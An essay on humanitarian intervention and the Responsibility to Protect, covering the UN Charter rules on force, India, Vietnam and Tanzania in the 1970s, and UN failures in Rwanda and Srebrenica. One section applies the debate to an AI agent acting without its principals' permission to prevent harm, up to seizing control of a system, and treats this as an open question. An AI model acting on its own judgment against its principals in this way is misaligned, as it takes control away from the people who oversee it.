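# Humanitarian intervention and the Responsibility to Protect as precedents for unauthorized rescue

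## What counts as unauthorized rescue, and what the law on force says

Humanitarian intervention is the use of armed force in another state, without its government's consent, with the stated aim of protecting people there from grave abuse. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), gave the best-known statement of the dispute over it in a speech to the General Assembly on 20 September 1999. He used the example of Rwanda in 1994, just before extremists from the Hutu majority set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. If a coalition of states had been ready to defend the Tutsi, but the Security Council, the UN body that can authorize force, had not promptly agreed, should the coalition have "stood aside and allowed the horror to unfold"?

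That spring NATO, the Western military alliance, had bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Albanians of Kosovo, without a mandate from the Council. Annan also questioned the opposite camp, who saw this as the start of a new era. He asked whether such interventions might undermine the "imperfect, yet resilient" post-war security system and set precedents with no clear criterion for who might invoke them, but he did not answer either question.

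The Rwandan coalition in Annan's question is imaginary, so it can serve as a case where the killing is certain, the rescuers are willing, and only permission is missing. Real cases are rarely this clear, so agreeing that the coalition should have acted commits nobody to very much. An opinion writer in The Jakarta Post made this point in 2026, after a New York Times essay had tied the question to the American and Israeli war on Iran. One can hold that the coalition should have gone into Rwanda and still reject that war, which Washington defended mainly as self-defence.

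Scholars define humanitarian intervention differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*, most definitions cover force whether or not anyone has authorized it, though some writers exclude authorized operations. Definitions also differ on motive, and the strictest exclude any intervention a state carries out partly for its own benefit. A definition based on stated aim lets one call an operation a humanitarian intervention and then ask whether the intervener meant what it claimed. Operations with the target state's consent fall outside the definition. In East Timor in 1999, for example, the Council authorized a force only after Indonesia had invited it, as Annan (1999) pointed out in *Two concepts of sovereignty*. Somalia in 1992 is a borderline case because it had no government to give or refuse consent.

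Some rescues have the Council's permission. The notes to *The So-called 'Right' of Humanitarian Intervention* (2000) list the Council's resolutions authorizing force in Somalia in 1992 and in Haiti in 1994. States also attempt rescues without permission, as NATO did over Kosovo. In other cases, forces are in a country with the Council's authorization but fail to protect the people around them, as happened in Rwanda. The Council did eventually authorize a French-led operation there, which began eleven weeks after the mass killing had started. Annan's question concerns unauthorized rescue, meaning protective action by an agent that has the power to act but no permission from the body entitled to give it.

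### The Charter's rules on force

The law on force starts with Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that binds every UN member. The article forbids members to use or threaten force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state" or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the ban is also a rule of customary law, which binds all states whatever treaties they have signed.

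Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Roberts recounts in *The United Nations and Humanitarian Intervention* that Britain pressed for such wording because it feared for its empire, and that former colonies now cite the article against intervention by powerful states. But the article's last clause exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to the peace.

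Chapter VII works in steps. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Massacre is not on the list, so the Council has to find that killing inside one country threatens the peace, as it has done several times since the end of the Cold War. It may then call on the parties to comply with provisional measures (Article 40) or impose measures short of force, such as cutting trade, communications and diplomatic ties (Article 41). Article 42 permits military action if the Council considers that those measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". Because of the words "would be", the Council does not have to try sanctions first while people die. The Charter's drafters expected members to place forces at the Council's call by special agreement, but members never concluded the agreements. The Council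 has no army of its own, so it authorizes governments that volunteer, which none is obliged to do. The Council is not obliged to authorize force either.

The other lawful ground for force is self-defence. Article 51, in the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, preserves the right of a state to defend itself, or of others to help it, "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". States that use this right must report to the Council at once. A population under attack by its own government is not a member of the UN, and no other state has been attacked. *When International Law Fails to Protect* (Opinio Juris, 2026) therefore concludes that internal repression, however grave, does not ordinarily justify force under Article 51. Regional organizations also need the Council's authorization for enforcement action, under Article 53.

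Authorization therefore depends on the Council's vote. A decision on anything but procedure needs the support of nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto the use of force against itself or its friends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* counts 162 resolutions blocked by Russia and the Soviet Union up to August 2026 and 95 American vetoes, many of them to protect Israel. France and Britain have cast none since 1989. These totals understate the veto's effect, because governments often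 do not put forward resolutions they expect to lose.

### Is there a humanitarian exception?

Most states and most international lawyers find no legal basis for unauthorized rescue by force. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) reports this as the prevailing view among states. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, says experts share it, though she draws partly on the Q&A, so the two sources are not fully independent. A Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary attributes the same view to the "vast majority of international lawyers" but gives no count.

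Those who consider unauthorized rescue illegal argue partly that the UN Charter bans force with two exceptions, and rescue is not one of them. The UN's 2005 endorsement of a "Responsibility to Protect" populations from atrocities did not add what Just Security calls a "third legal pathway". The Court's 1986 judgment on American conduct towards Nicaragua also supports their view, holding that force "could not be the appropriate method to monitor or ensure" respect for human rights. That is strong language, but the case concerned support for rebels and the mining of harbours, not a genuine rescue.

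Supporters of intervention often rely on customary law rather than the treaty. Customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that the law permits or requires it. E-International Relations' *Is Humanitarian Intervention Legal?* describes the classic doctrine, under which custom allows a state to use force to protect another state's people, on its own assessment of the facts and the law, provided that its motives are truly humanitarian. But evidence that states believe this is hard to find. In 1965 the General Assembly declared, by 109 votes to none with one abstention, that no state may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". Vaughan Lowe and Antonios Tzanakopoulos, whose survey appears in Opinio Juris' *Why Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention Is Illegal and Potentially Criminal* (2017), call the reaction outside NATO to the Kosovo intervention "overwhelmingly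 negative". The Non-Aligned Movement, with well over half the UN's members, condemned the bombing. It is hard to see how a custom could form when most of the states it would bind protest against it.

A minority of lawyers argue that the text of Article 2(4) forbids only force directed against territorial integrity, political independence or the UN's purposes. On their reading, a force that stops a massacre and then leaves does not annex territory or subjugate anyone. It would even serve the UN's purposes, since Article 1 lists respect for human rights among them. Fernando Tesón, one of the best-known defenders of intervention, goes further and interprets the Charter through an explicitly ethical theory of international law.

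Opponents reply that an army which enters a country against its government's will and fights its soldiers has violated that country's territorial integrity in any ordinary sense of the words, however soon it leaves. Intervention also threatens political independence, because when a government is doing the killing, the surest way to stop it may be to remove that government. Among the Charter's purposes, Article 1 includes "promoting and encouraging" human rights through cooperation, which is hard to read as permission to invade, and it puts peace first, through collective measures. Roberts adds that humanitarian intervention was not explicitly an issue when the Allies negotiated the Charter, even though they knew of the Nazi killings. A general ban covers cases that its drafters did not discuss, although defenders may take this silence as room for an exception. On the wording alone, the opponents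 seem to have the better argument.

Not everyone accepts the majority view. Britain claims that international law permits intervention in exceptional cases, and restated its conditions in 2018 over Syria. The evidence of "extreme humanitarian distress on a large scale" must be convincing and generally accepted, there must be no practicable alternative to force, and the force must be necessary, proportionate and limited to relief. Kleczkowska (2020), in *The Illegality of Humanitarian Intervention*, contests the claim. D'Alessandra and the Just Security experts grant that support for an exception has grown since the 1980s, but still call that position an outlier. Roberts doubts that the law has, or could have, a definite general answer, and notes that two contributors to the same standard commentary on the Charter disagree. Roberts's view may concede too much to the dissenters, given how states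 have voted and protested, but it is a fair warning against treating the rule as beyond argument.

### Lawful, legitimate, and what the Council's silence means

An act is legal if it conforms to law, and legitimate if it is justified, or accepted as justified, all things considered. An independent commission judged NATO's action over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate". An intervention can also be legal but illegitimate, when the intervener has permission and uses it badly.

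Writing for DAWN, a human-rights organization, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that unilateral intervention could be a bad idea even if it were lawful. For him, that depends on whether states are likely to use force for genuinely humanitarian ends and whether such force is likely to prevent atrocities. His answer to both is "Definitely not", chiefly because states too powerful to be held to account will use protection as a pretext. In *The Illegality of ‘Genuine’ Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention*, Heller distinguishes the claim that genuine rescue is lawful from the claim that it ought to be, which supporters tend to conflate. He concludes by warning that calling such rescue lawful erodes a ban that is clearer than most rules of international law, with no benefit that he can see.

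If the law should stay strict and Annan's Rwandan coalition should still intervene, the coalition has to break the law and take the consequences. Some lawyers try to soften this conclusion by appealing to necessity. They argue that rescue breaches the Charter, but that the emergency justifies the breach, excuses it or at least reduces the blame. Their critics answer that an excuse that powerful states can rely on in advance works much like a permission.

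The reason permission is missing also matters. Two days before his speech, Annan had put the Rwandan case in *The Economist*, writing that the Council "had refused or delayed" its approval; in the Assembly he spoke only of approval that did not come promptly. Refusal and delay are the same in law, since without a decision there is no authorization, but they differ greatly as evidence about whether a rescue is justified. If seven of the fifteen members withhold their votes, the proposal fails without any veto, and a would-be rescuer has some reason to think that it has misjudged the case. If fourteen are in favour and one permanent member blocks the proposal, the rescuer may learn little beyond that member's interests. An intervener that never asks, as in Annan's description of Kosovo, gets neither kind of information, even if it has good grounds to expect a veto.

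One objection to this ranking is that members accepted the veto as part of the procedure when they joined, so a blocked resolution counts as a refusal, and a state that discounts the vetoes it dislikes is substituting its own judgment for the Council's. One delegate argued this in the Assembly's debate that October, insisting that military force requires a Council decision even as a last resort (United Nations, 1999). The objection is sound as a statement of the law but weaker as an account of legitimacy, because Article 24 of the Charter gives the Council its responsibility "to ensure prompt and effective action", and a Council that cannot act at all during a genocide is not doing what its members empowered it to do.

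### The question for an AI agent

A similar question arises for an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing files, as well as producing text. Suppose the agent detects impending grave harm and could stop it, but has no permission from its principals, the people or organizations whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Annan's questions, "Under whose authority?" and "with what means of intervention?", apply almost word for word. As in the state cases, evidence, motive, authority, means and accountability bear on the answer. How much did the intervener know, and could anyone else check it? Was it trying to protect the victims, or pursuing some other end? Had those entitled to decide refused, failed to decide, or never heard of the matter? Annan wanted "intervention" to cover everything from the most peaceful step to the most coercive,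 and an agent's options have a similar range, from alerting a person to seizing control of a system. The comparison may be weakest on accountability. A state that uses force unlawfully can owe reparation, and its leaders can in principle stand trial, but it is not obvious what it would mean for an AI agent to answer for a mistaken rescue, except through the people who built or deployed it.

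## India, Vietnam and Tanzania in the 1970s: invasions that ended mass killing

In the 1970s three states each invaded a neighbour and stopped large-scale killing there. India defeated Pakistan's army in East Pakistan in 1971, Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in January 1979, and Tanzania drove Idi Amin out of Uganda that April. None had the Security Council's authorization. Defenders of unauthorized rescue rely heavily on these cases, especially India's. At the time, though, all three governments justified their actions mainly as self-defence.

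### India in East Pakistan, 1971

Pakistan then had two wings, separated by more than a thousand miles. In the election of December 1970, the Awami League, which wanted autonomy for the Bengali east, won 167 of the east's 169 seats, which gave it a majority in the national assembly. Yahya Khan, the military ruler, postponed the assembly's first session, and on the night of 25 March 1971 his army attacked the League and its supporters. Prott (2022), in *‘We have to tread warily’*, puts the civilian deaths in that first assault at 4,000 to 6,000.

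The killing went on for nine months. The International Commission of Jurists (1972), a lawyers' organization that promotes the rule of law, set up an enquiry that found indiscriminate killing, rape, the destruction of villages and an attempt to exterminate or drive out a large part of the Hindu population. Estimates based on its report start at a million dead. Orchard (2013), in *Humanitarian Intervention and the Legacies of Security Council (In)action*, gives at least 300,000, while Bangladesh's official figure is three million. The number of refugees is less disputed. Between eight and ten million people fled to India, and Western and UN observers thought the Indian counts were broadly reliable.

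India did not invade until more than eight months after the crackdown began. The day after it began, P. N. Haksar, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's private secretary, noted that Pakistan was a member of the UN and that interference would win India no goodwill. India interfered anyway. It backed Bengali guerrillas in order to "bleed" the Pakistani army, as Prott recounts, kept UN officials out of the refugee camps, and pressed refugees not to go home without a political settlement. Meanwhile, American diplomats and the UN's refugee agency were working for an early return. Prott argues that these covert efforts cancelled each other out and pushed the region towards war. India's obstruction of an early return complicates the claim that it used force only as a last resort, although return was probably a poor alternative, since millions of Hindus would have been going back to a country whose army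 was hunting them.

On 3 December Pakistan's air force struck Indian airfields. India invaded on both fronts and recognized Bangladesh on 6 December. Pakistan surrendered on 16 December.

India's delegate told the Security Council on 4 December that his country had "the purest of motives and the purest of intentions", which were to rescue the people of East Bengal. This was the clearest appeal to rescue by any of the three governments. But in the same speech he complained that Pakistan had turned its guns on India, and said India had decided to silence them to save its own civilians. India also claimed to be helping the new government of Bangladesh, which it recognized only after the invasion had begun. By the end of the debates, India was justifying the invasion as self-defence.

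India's talk of rescue may have been sincere even though it fell back on self-defence. Gary Bass traces the argument within India in *The Indian Way of Humanitarian Intervention* (2015), and Bommakanti (2017) draws on his account in *India's Evolving Views on Responsibility to Protect (R2P) and Humanitarian Interventions*. The opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan insisted that the events were not an internal matter for Pakistan alone, and Haksar himself came to accept that India could not look on with "calm detachment". Public and parliamentary outrage pushed the government towards war, which is hard to explain if the humanitarian case was a cover for strategy. The International Commission of Jurists rejected both of India's legal grounds, self-defence and aid to a new government, but concluded that the invasion "would have been justified if she had acted under the doctrine of humanitarian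 intervention".

Orchard points out that the killing in East Pakistan never reached the UN Security Council's agenda. The Council took up the crisis only on 4 December, once India and Pakistan were at war. Bommakanti writes that India sought the Council's approval to intervene and was denied it, but a formal refusal is hard to reconcile with how late the Council took up the crisis. India had appealed to governments and the UN to act, which is different from asking permission to invade.

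The United States drafted a Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops, but the Soviet Union, India's ally, vetoed it. In *Security Council resolution 303* (1971), the Council then referred the question to the General Assembly by eleven votes to none, with four abstentions, citing the "lack of unanimity of its permanent members". It invoked Uniting for Peace, a 1950 procedure for matters on which vetoes have prevented the Council from acting, although the Assembly was already in regular session, as the United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* notes.

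The next day the Assembly voted 104 to 11, with 10 abstentions, to adopt resolution 2793, which called on both countries to cease fire and withdraw their troops. The roll call, in the UN General Assembly's *Question considered by the Security Council at its 1606th, 1607th and 1608th* (1971), shows how isolated India was. Only Bhutan, the Soviet Union and eight members of the Soviet camp voted with it. Britain and France abstained. Egypt, Yugoslavia and Indonesia, which had helped India found the Non-Aligned Movement, voted in favour, as did Tanzania and Uganda.

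Lawyers have disagreed over what the vote meant. Oscar Schachter took the resolution to be clearly directed at India. Fernando Tesón, who defends intervention, points to the many speeches that urged a political settlement inside Pakistan. Schachter seems closer to the truth, since the Assembly met because of the war and chiefly demanded that the troops go home, though it did not name India as an aggressor. The American delegate called the March crackdown "a tragic mistake" but denied that it could justify India's invasion, and most governments likewise seem to have treated the atrocities as mitigation at best.

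The war ended nine days after the vote. More than nine million refugees had gone home by late February 1972, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Indian troops left Bangladesh within about three months of the surrender.

### Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978 to 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, took Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975. They emptied the cities, forced people to work on the land, and killed officials of the old government, educated people, minorities and eventually many of their own members. Most estimates of the deaths from execution, hunger, disease and overwork are between one and a half and two million, in a country of fewer than eight million people. This was a far larger share of the population than died in East Pakistan, even on the highest Bangladeshi figure.

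Vietnam invaded Cambodia in response to border raids, not to stop the Khmer Rouge's mass killing of Cambodians. From 1977, Khmer Rouge units had raided Vietnamese border villages and massacred civilians in some of them. Vietnam sent a large force across the border in the last week of December 1978, captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, and installed a government of Cambodians who had broken with Pol Pot.

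At the Security Council, Vietnam's delegate described two separate wars, one in which Vietnam was defending itself against attacks on its border and another in which the Cambodian people had overthrown their rulers. The delegate cited Khmer Rouge atrocities as the Cambodians' reason to revolt, and did not claim that Vietnam had a right to rescue them. Few delegates believed that the second war had happened, since Vietnam's army had clearly taken the capital.

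The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution calling for foreign forces to withdraw, but the debate still went badly for Vietnam. France's delegate warned that it would be extremely dangerous to accept that a regime's detestable character could justify foreign intervention. In the autumn the General Assembly voted to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. In November it passed resolution 34/22 by a wide majority, calling for all foreign forces to withdraw. The Khmer Rouge had killed something like a fifth of Cambodia's people, and most of the survivors lived under a different government. It still held the seat through the 1980s, from 1982 in a coalition with two non-communist groups.

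Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia until 1989. They fought Chinese-armed Khmer Rouge remnants along the Thai border and kept in power a one-party government that depended on Hanoi.

### Tanzania in Uganda, 1978 to 1979

Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971. His soldiers and security services murdered his opponents and members of ethnic groups whose loyalty he doubted. Estimates of the number killed range from about 100,000 to 500,000, and none is based on a careful count.

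In October 1978 Ugandan forces occupied a strip of north-western Tanzania, and on 1 November Amin announced that all territory north of the Kagera River was now part of Uganda. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's president, called this an act of war. A week later Amin offered to withdraw if the Organization of African Unity would guarantee that Tanzania would neither invade Uganda nor support Ugandan exiles. Nyerere rejected the conditions and launched an offensive on 12 November. Amin's troops pulled back, but in early 1979 the Tanzanian army and Ugandan exiles crossed the border, and in April they took Kampala, the capital.

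Nyerere, like the Vietnamese, said there were two wars, Tanzania's against an aggressor and the Ugandans' own against a tyrant. Few governments objected to the invasion. The Security Council and the General Assembly passed no resolution on it, and although Sudan and Nigeria criticized Tanzania at an African summit that July, other governments dealt routinely with Amin's successors. Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown, returned to power and replaced them after a disputed election in 1980. His army's war against rebels killed civilians, by some estimates as many as Amin had.

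### Why the reception differed

Governments did not judge these invasions mainly by the lives at stake. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia had the most at stake, yet it met the most hostile reception of the three. Alliances explain much of this. Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union weeks before it invaded, and China, the United States and most of Vietnam's non-communist neighbours saw the fall of Phnom Penh as an extension of Soviet power. In 1971 the United States was using Pakistan as its channel to China, which gave it a reason to side with Pakistan against India. Uganda's Idi Amin, whom Tanzania overthrew, had few allies beyond Libya, which sent troops to help him.

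But alliances cannot explain all 104 votes of December 1971. Many of those governments had no stake in the Cold War quarrel over Pakistan but did care about preserving borders. Quite a few had restive provinces of their own, so an invasion that split a member state in two set an especially dangerous precedent for them. Tanzania, by contrast, took no territory and created no new state, and Amin had already broken the rule that African governments cared about most when he announced an annexation.

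The invader's conduct after the invasion also affected how other states responded. India left Bangladesh to Bengali leaders who had won an election, and within months most governments were dealing with the new state. Vietnam stayed in Cambodia, so other states could keep treating its invasion as ongoing aggression, which made it easier to let the ousted regime keep its UN seat. That doesn't excuse the decision, because a government could have condemned the invasion and still voted to leave the seat empty, and some argued for doing so.

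India, Vietnam and Tanzania had reasons to plead self-defence rather than rescue. Few states accepted rescue as an exception to the ban on force, and India and Tanzania had long defended non-intervention. All three could also point to a real attack. But self-defence justifies only the force needed to repel an attack. Pakistan's air strikes did not obviously require India to detach half the country, nor did the raids on Vietnam's border obviously require it to replace the government in Phnom Penh. Tanzania had largely recovered its territory before it marched on Kampala. In each case the killing stopped because the invader went beyond repelling the attack and ended the killers' rule, which is the part of the operation that self-defence justifies least well.

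None of the three governments rested its case for invading on a right of rescue, which weakens the invasions as precedents for such a right in customary law. Franck and Rodley (1973) described the Indian case in *After Bangladesh* as a conflict between two aims of international law, peace and justice. The moral argument for the invasions does not depend on how the governments justified them, but it must answer the objection that none of the three acted mainly for the victims.

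### Mixed motives and right intention

Indian strategists spoke openly about what their country stood to gain. K. Subrahmanyam, the best known of them, argued in April 1971 that the break-up of Pakistan would alter the politics of South Asia, and he called the crisis an opportunity "the like of which will never come again". The political scientist Ian Hall therefore finds "ulterior" motives in India's intervention, though he grants that its motives were mixed. Bommakanti replies that the government declined to follow Subrahmanyam's advice in the spring and would have accepted a federal Pakistan. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because Bommakanti also concedes that the army was in no position to move quickly. He also argues that motives alone do not decide an intervention's legitimacy, which depends on what it does for the people it is meant to help, and that India's intervention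 "secured Bengali dignity".

Much of this debate relies on John Stuart Mill's distinction in *Utilitarianism* between intention, what an agent wills to do, and motive, the feeling that makes him will it. Someone who saves a drowning man does right even if he hopes for a reward. A tyrant who saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him does something different, because the rescue is only the first step of a worse act. India's wish to weaken a rival looks like the first rescuer's hope of a reward, which is a motive. India intended to expel the Pakistani army from East Pakistan, which was what the victims needed.

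Vietnam's invasion is harder to classify. If removing the Khmer Rouge was a complete act, then a secure border was Vietnam's reward for it, and Mill would approve. If it was the first step in making Cambodia a dependency, the case is somewhat closer to that of Mill's tyrant, who saves a man from drowning in order to torture him, though the decade of occupation was not comparable to what Pol Pot had done. The dispute over Vietnam is mostly about whether the removal and the occupation were one act or two, which Mill's distinction does not settle.

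Michael Walzer judged interventions by the invader's conduct. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he counted India's invasion as humanitarian because India's various motives all led it to do what the Bengalis wanted, and because its forces soon left without imposing political control on the new state. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia initially meets this standard, since most Cambodians were glad to be rid of the Khmer Rouge, but Vietnam's later conduct does not.

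Tesón (2001), in *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, defines permissible intervention as proportionate force "aimed at ending tyranny or anarchy", welcomed by the victims and undertaken "in principle" by a liberal government or alliance. It must also respect the doctrine of double effect, which tolerates foreseen but unintended harm to bystanders if the harm is not out of proportion to the good. The intervener must also promote or restore institutions that protect people's dignity. Vietnam, a one-party state that set up another, would seem to fail on two counts, unless "in principle" leaves room for exceptions. If the definition does exclude Vietnam, it implies that the Cambodians should have waited for a liberal rescuer, which is hard to believe, since no liberal government was offering to rescue them in 1978.

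In *Saving Strangers* (2000), Nicholas Wheeler started from the victims' position. He asked whether there was a supreme humanitarian emergency, and whether force was a last resort, was proportionate, and had a good chance of a humanitarian result. On his account, self-interested motives disqualify an intervention only if they or the means chosen undermine that result. Wheeler thought other states should have treated Vietnam's invasion as justified, and as of January 1979 the invasion meets his test fairly easily.

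Over the following decade, Vietnamese troops kept the Khmer Rouge from returning to power, which helped the rescue last. But the occupation also gave China and others a reason to keep arming the Khmer Rouge, which prolonged the war. Cambodians were far better off than they had been in 1978, though probably worse off than they would have been under an early handover to a neutral administration, which nobody was offering to provide.

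Alex Bellamy, in *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention* (2004), objected that those who judge by motive and those who judge by outcome both neglect intention. A state that invades to annex a province and incidentally disperses a death squad would pass a pure outcome test. Most people would not call that a rescue, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of humanitarian intervention excludes conquest. Intention is also easier to judge than motive, because it shows in a state's plans, in how its army fights and in what the army does after winning.

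Those traces count against Vietnam, which arrived with a client government ready to install, but they are not conclusive. Vietnam plainly intended both to destroy the regime that was doing the killing and to control what came next. Its intentions were as mixed as its motives, so judging intentions instead of motives helps less than Bellamy's argument suggests. Interveners also have reasons to hide their intentions, and Vietnam denied that it had overthrown anyone.

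Another weakness of the outcome test is that its result depends on when it is applied. Tanzania's invasion looked like a success in 1979 and much less of one by the mid-1980s, when Obote's army was killing civilians in the countryside north of Kampala. Governments that had to respond to Vietnam's invasion in the first weeks of 1979 could not know the outcome. They could know what the Khmer Rouge had done, and they guessed correctly that Vietnam meant to stay. That gave them grounds to press for a withdrawal, but no good reason to keep Pol Pot's delegates in the Assembly.

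## Rwanda, Srebrenica and later missions: UN forces that did not protect civilians

The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the genocide began, and a Dutch battalion in the Bosnian town of Srebrenica when Serb forces took it in July 1995. These cases differ from Annan's question about Rwanda, in which the imagined rescuers have soldiers and are willing to act, and lack only the Security Council's permission. Annan ran the UN's peacekeeping department during both massacres. As Secretary-General, he later appointed the inquiry into Rwanda and issued the report on Srebrenica, and both are unusually frank about his former department.

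### Rwanda, 1994

In October 1993 the Council set up a mission, UNAMIR, to help Rwanda's government and the Tutsi-led rebels of the Rwandese Patriotic Front carry out a peace agreement. A reconnaissance team under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, who became the mission's commander, estimated that the task needed 4,500 troops. According to the UN's 1999 independent inquiry, officials in New York asked for 2,548 because they did not expect the Council to approve more. The United States had suggested sending 100. The Council removed a proposal that the peacekeepers help recover illegal weapons. It let them "contribute to the security of the city of Kigali", the capital, within a weapons-secure area that the two parties were to establish.

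On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The man had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in twenty minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw, and offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire admitted it might be a trap, but he intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance only on how to protect the informant.

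The replies, sent in Annan's name and signed by his deputy Iqbal Riza, forbade the raid as beyond the mandate and stressed the need to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". They instructed Dallaire and the mission's political head to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, on the assumption that he did not know what his own party's militia was doing. When they did, Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back, and his party's chairman reportedly ordered the weapons handed out faster.

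The inquiry did not fault UN headquarters' reading of the mandate, since the Council had deliberately weakened the wording on weapons. But it criticized Annan and Riza for telling neither the Secretary-General nor the Council about the cable. It also criticized the lack of follow-up, finding no evidence that anyone asked the Council to fix the mandate, although Dallaire kept pressing into February for permission to search for arms. The inquiry conceded that a raid on 135 guns would not have prevented the genocide, but the militia learned from the refusal that the UN would not look for its weapons.

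On 6 April unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and the killing began within hours. The next morning Dallaire warned Riza that he might have to use force to save the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. Riza confirmed that the troops were not to fire until fired upon. In November Dallaire had sent New York draft rules of engagement that allowed "all available means" against ethnic killings, but he had never received a formal answer. Rwandan soldiers found the prime minister in a compound of UN volunteers and shot her. Other soldiers disarmed and murdered ten of the Belgians sent to guard her, much as the informant had predicted.

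About 2,000 people took refuge at a technical school in Kigali because Belgian peacekeepers were there. The Belgians left on 11 April, once French troops had collected the foreigners, and the soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of those who stayed behind. Two days earlier, UN headquarters had told Dallaire that he could go beyond his mandate, at his discretion and short of combat, if this was "essential for the evacuation of foreign nationals". Together with the January cables, this suggests that the wording of the mandate was not the only obstacle.

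Belgium then withdrew its contingent and lobbied for the whole mission to leave, while Nigeria proposed strengthening it. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the mission to about 270 troops. Eight days later, with perhaps 200,000 people dead, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider, and on 17 May it authorized a new force, planned at 5,500, to protect Rwandans. The UN could not find governments willing to send the soldiers. By 25 July, when the genocide was over and some 800,000 people were dead, 550 troops were in the country.

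The inquiry named a lack of resources and will as the overriding failure, and held that a force of 2,500 "should have been able to stop or at least limit" the massacres. That judgement applies to 2,500 capable soldiers, which Dallaire did not have. The Bangladeshi contingent had arrived without basic supplies and within days stopped answering his orders, and only five of the mission's armoured carriers worked. The peacekeepers who remained, mostly Ghanaians and Tunisians, still saved people. The mission's records show that it moved 3,904 displaced people during fighting in Kigali between late May and 20 June.

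### Srebrenica, 1995

The Council declared Srebrenica, a besieged Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) enclave, a safe area in April 1993. It soon gave the UN force in Bosnia a mandate to "deter attacks" on Srebrenica and five other such areas. The Secretary-General had advised that deterrence by strength would take about 34,000 more troops. The Council instead chose a "light option" of around 7,600 and relied on the threat of NATO air power to make up for the smaller force. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), known as the *Srebrenica Report*, gives a figure of up to 20,000 deaths in and around the safe areas.

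Under agreements made in 1993, Srebrenica's defenders had handed many of their weapons to the UN. When the Bosnian Serb army attacked on 6 July 1995, the Bosniak commander asked for the weapons back and the Dutch refused. One of the Dutch commander's superiors later explained that the UN, not the Bosniaks, was responsible for defending the enclave. The defenders had never fully disarmed, and they had some newer anti-tank weapons they could not operate. Even so, a protector that collects people's weapons and then does not fight may leave them worse off than if it had never come.

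The Dutch commander's main recourse was close air support, meaning NATO strikes on forces attacking his troops. Requests had to go from the battalion through Tuzla and Sarajevo to Zagreb. He asked on 6 July, and Tuzla agreed, but the chief of staff in Sarajevo, also a Dutch officer, discouraged the request because he thought it did not meet the Force Commander's restrictive criteria. The same officer discouraged a second request on 8 July. Neither request got past Sarajevo, so on 9 July an aide in Zagreb told the UN's envoy that none had arrived. The next day an official briefed the Security Council without mentioning the requests and wrongly said that Bosniaks had fired on a UN vehicle.

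On 9 July the UN warned the Serbs that aircraft would strike if they attacked a "blocking position" south of the town, which consisted of about fifty soldiers and six armoured vehicles. The Serbs went round it. The warning may have suggested to them that NATO would protect only the peacekeepers. Another request for air support, approved by Tuzla and Sarajevo, reached Zagreb on the evening of 10 July, but the Force Commander put off a decision, partly for fear of hitting friendly troops in the dark. On 11 July NATO aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill some thirty Dutch soldiers they were holding, the strikes stopped, and the town fell. In the days that followed, Serb forces deported the women and children and killed at least 8,372 people, according to Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024).

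Earlier strikes might have mattered. Serb documents suggest that the commanders at first aimed only to shrink the enclave, and decided to take all of it only after advancing more easily than they expected. Serb officials from the area told the UN that they went on once they judged the peacekeepers unwilling or unable to stop them. The officials had reasons to blame the UN, but UN military observers had written much the same on 9 July, before anyone had reason to make excuses.

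According to a Dutch documentary covered by DutchNews.nl (2015), the United States, France and Britain decided in May 1995 to cancel air strikes and did not tell the Dutch. If so, the decision could explain why the criteria were so strict. But officers in Sarajevo made the refusals of 6 and 8 July on their own reading of those criteria, so the refusals can be explained without it.

### What later missions did when attacks came

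In 1999, after these failures, the Council began to include the protection of civilians in peacekeeping mandates and to authorize force for it. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (2014), in its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates*, examined how eight missions had used that authority. It counted 507 incidents involving attacks on civilians in the Secretary-General's reports to the Council for 2010 to 2013. Missions reported an immediate military or political response to 101 of them, or 20 per cent. The rate ranged from 68 per cent in Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, to under 10 per cent in South Sudan and Haiti. The reports describe no response during any of the ten deadliest attacks.

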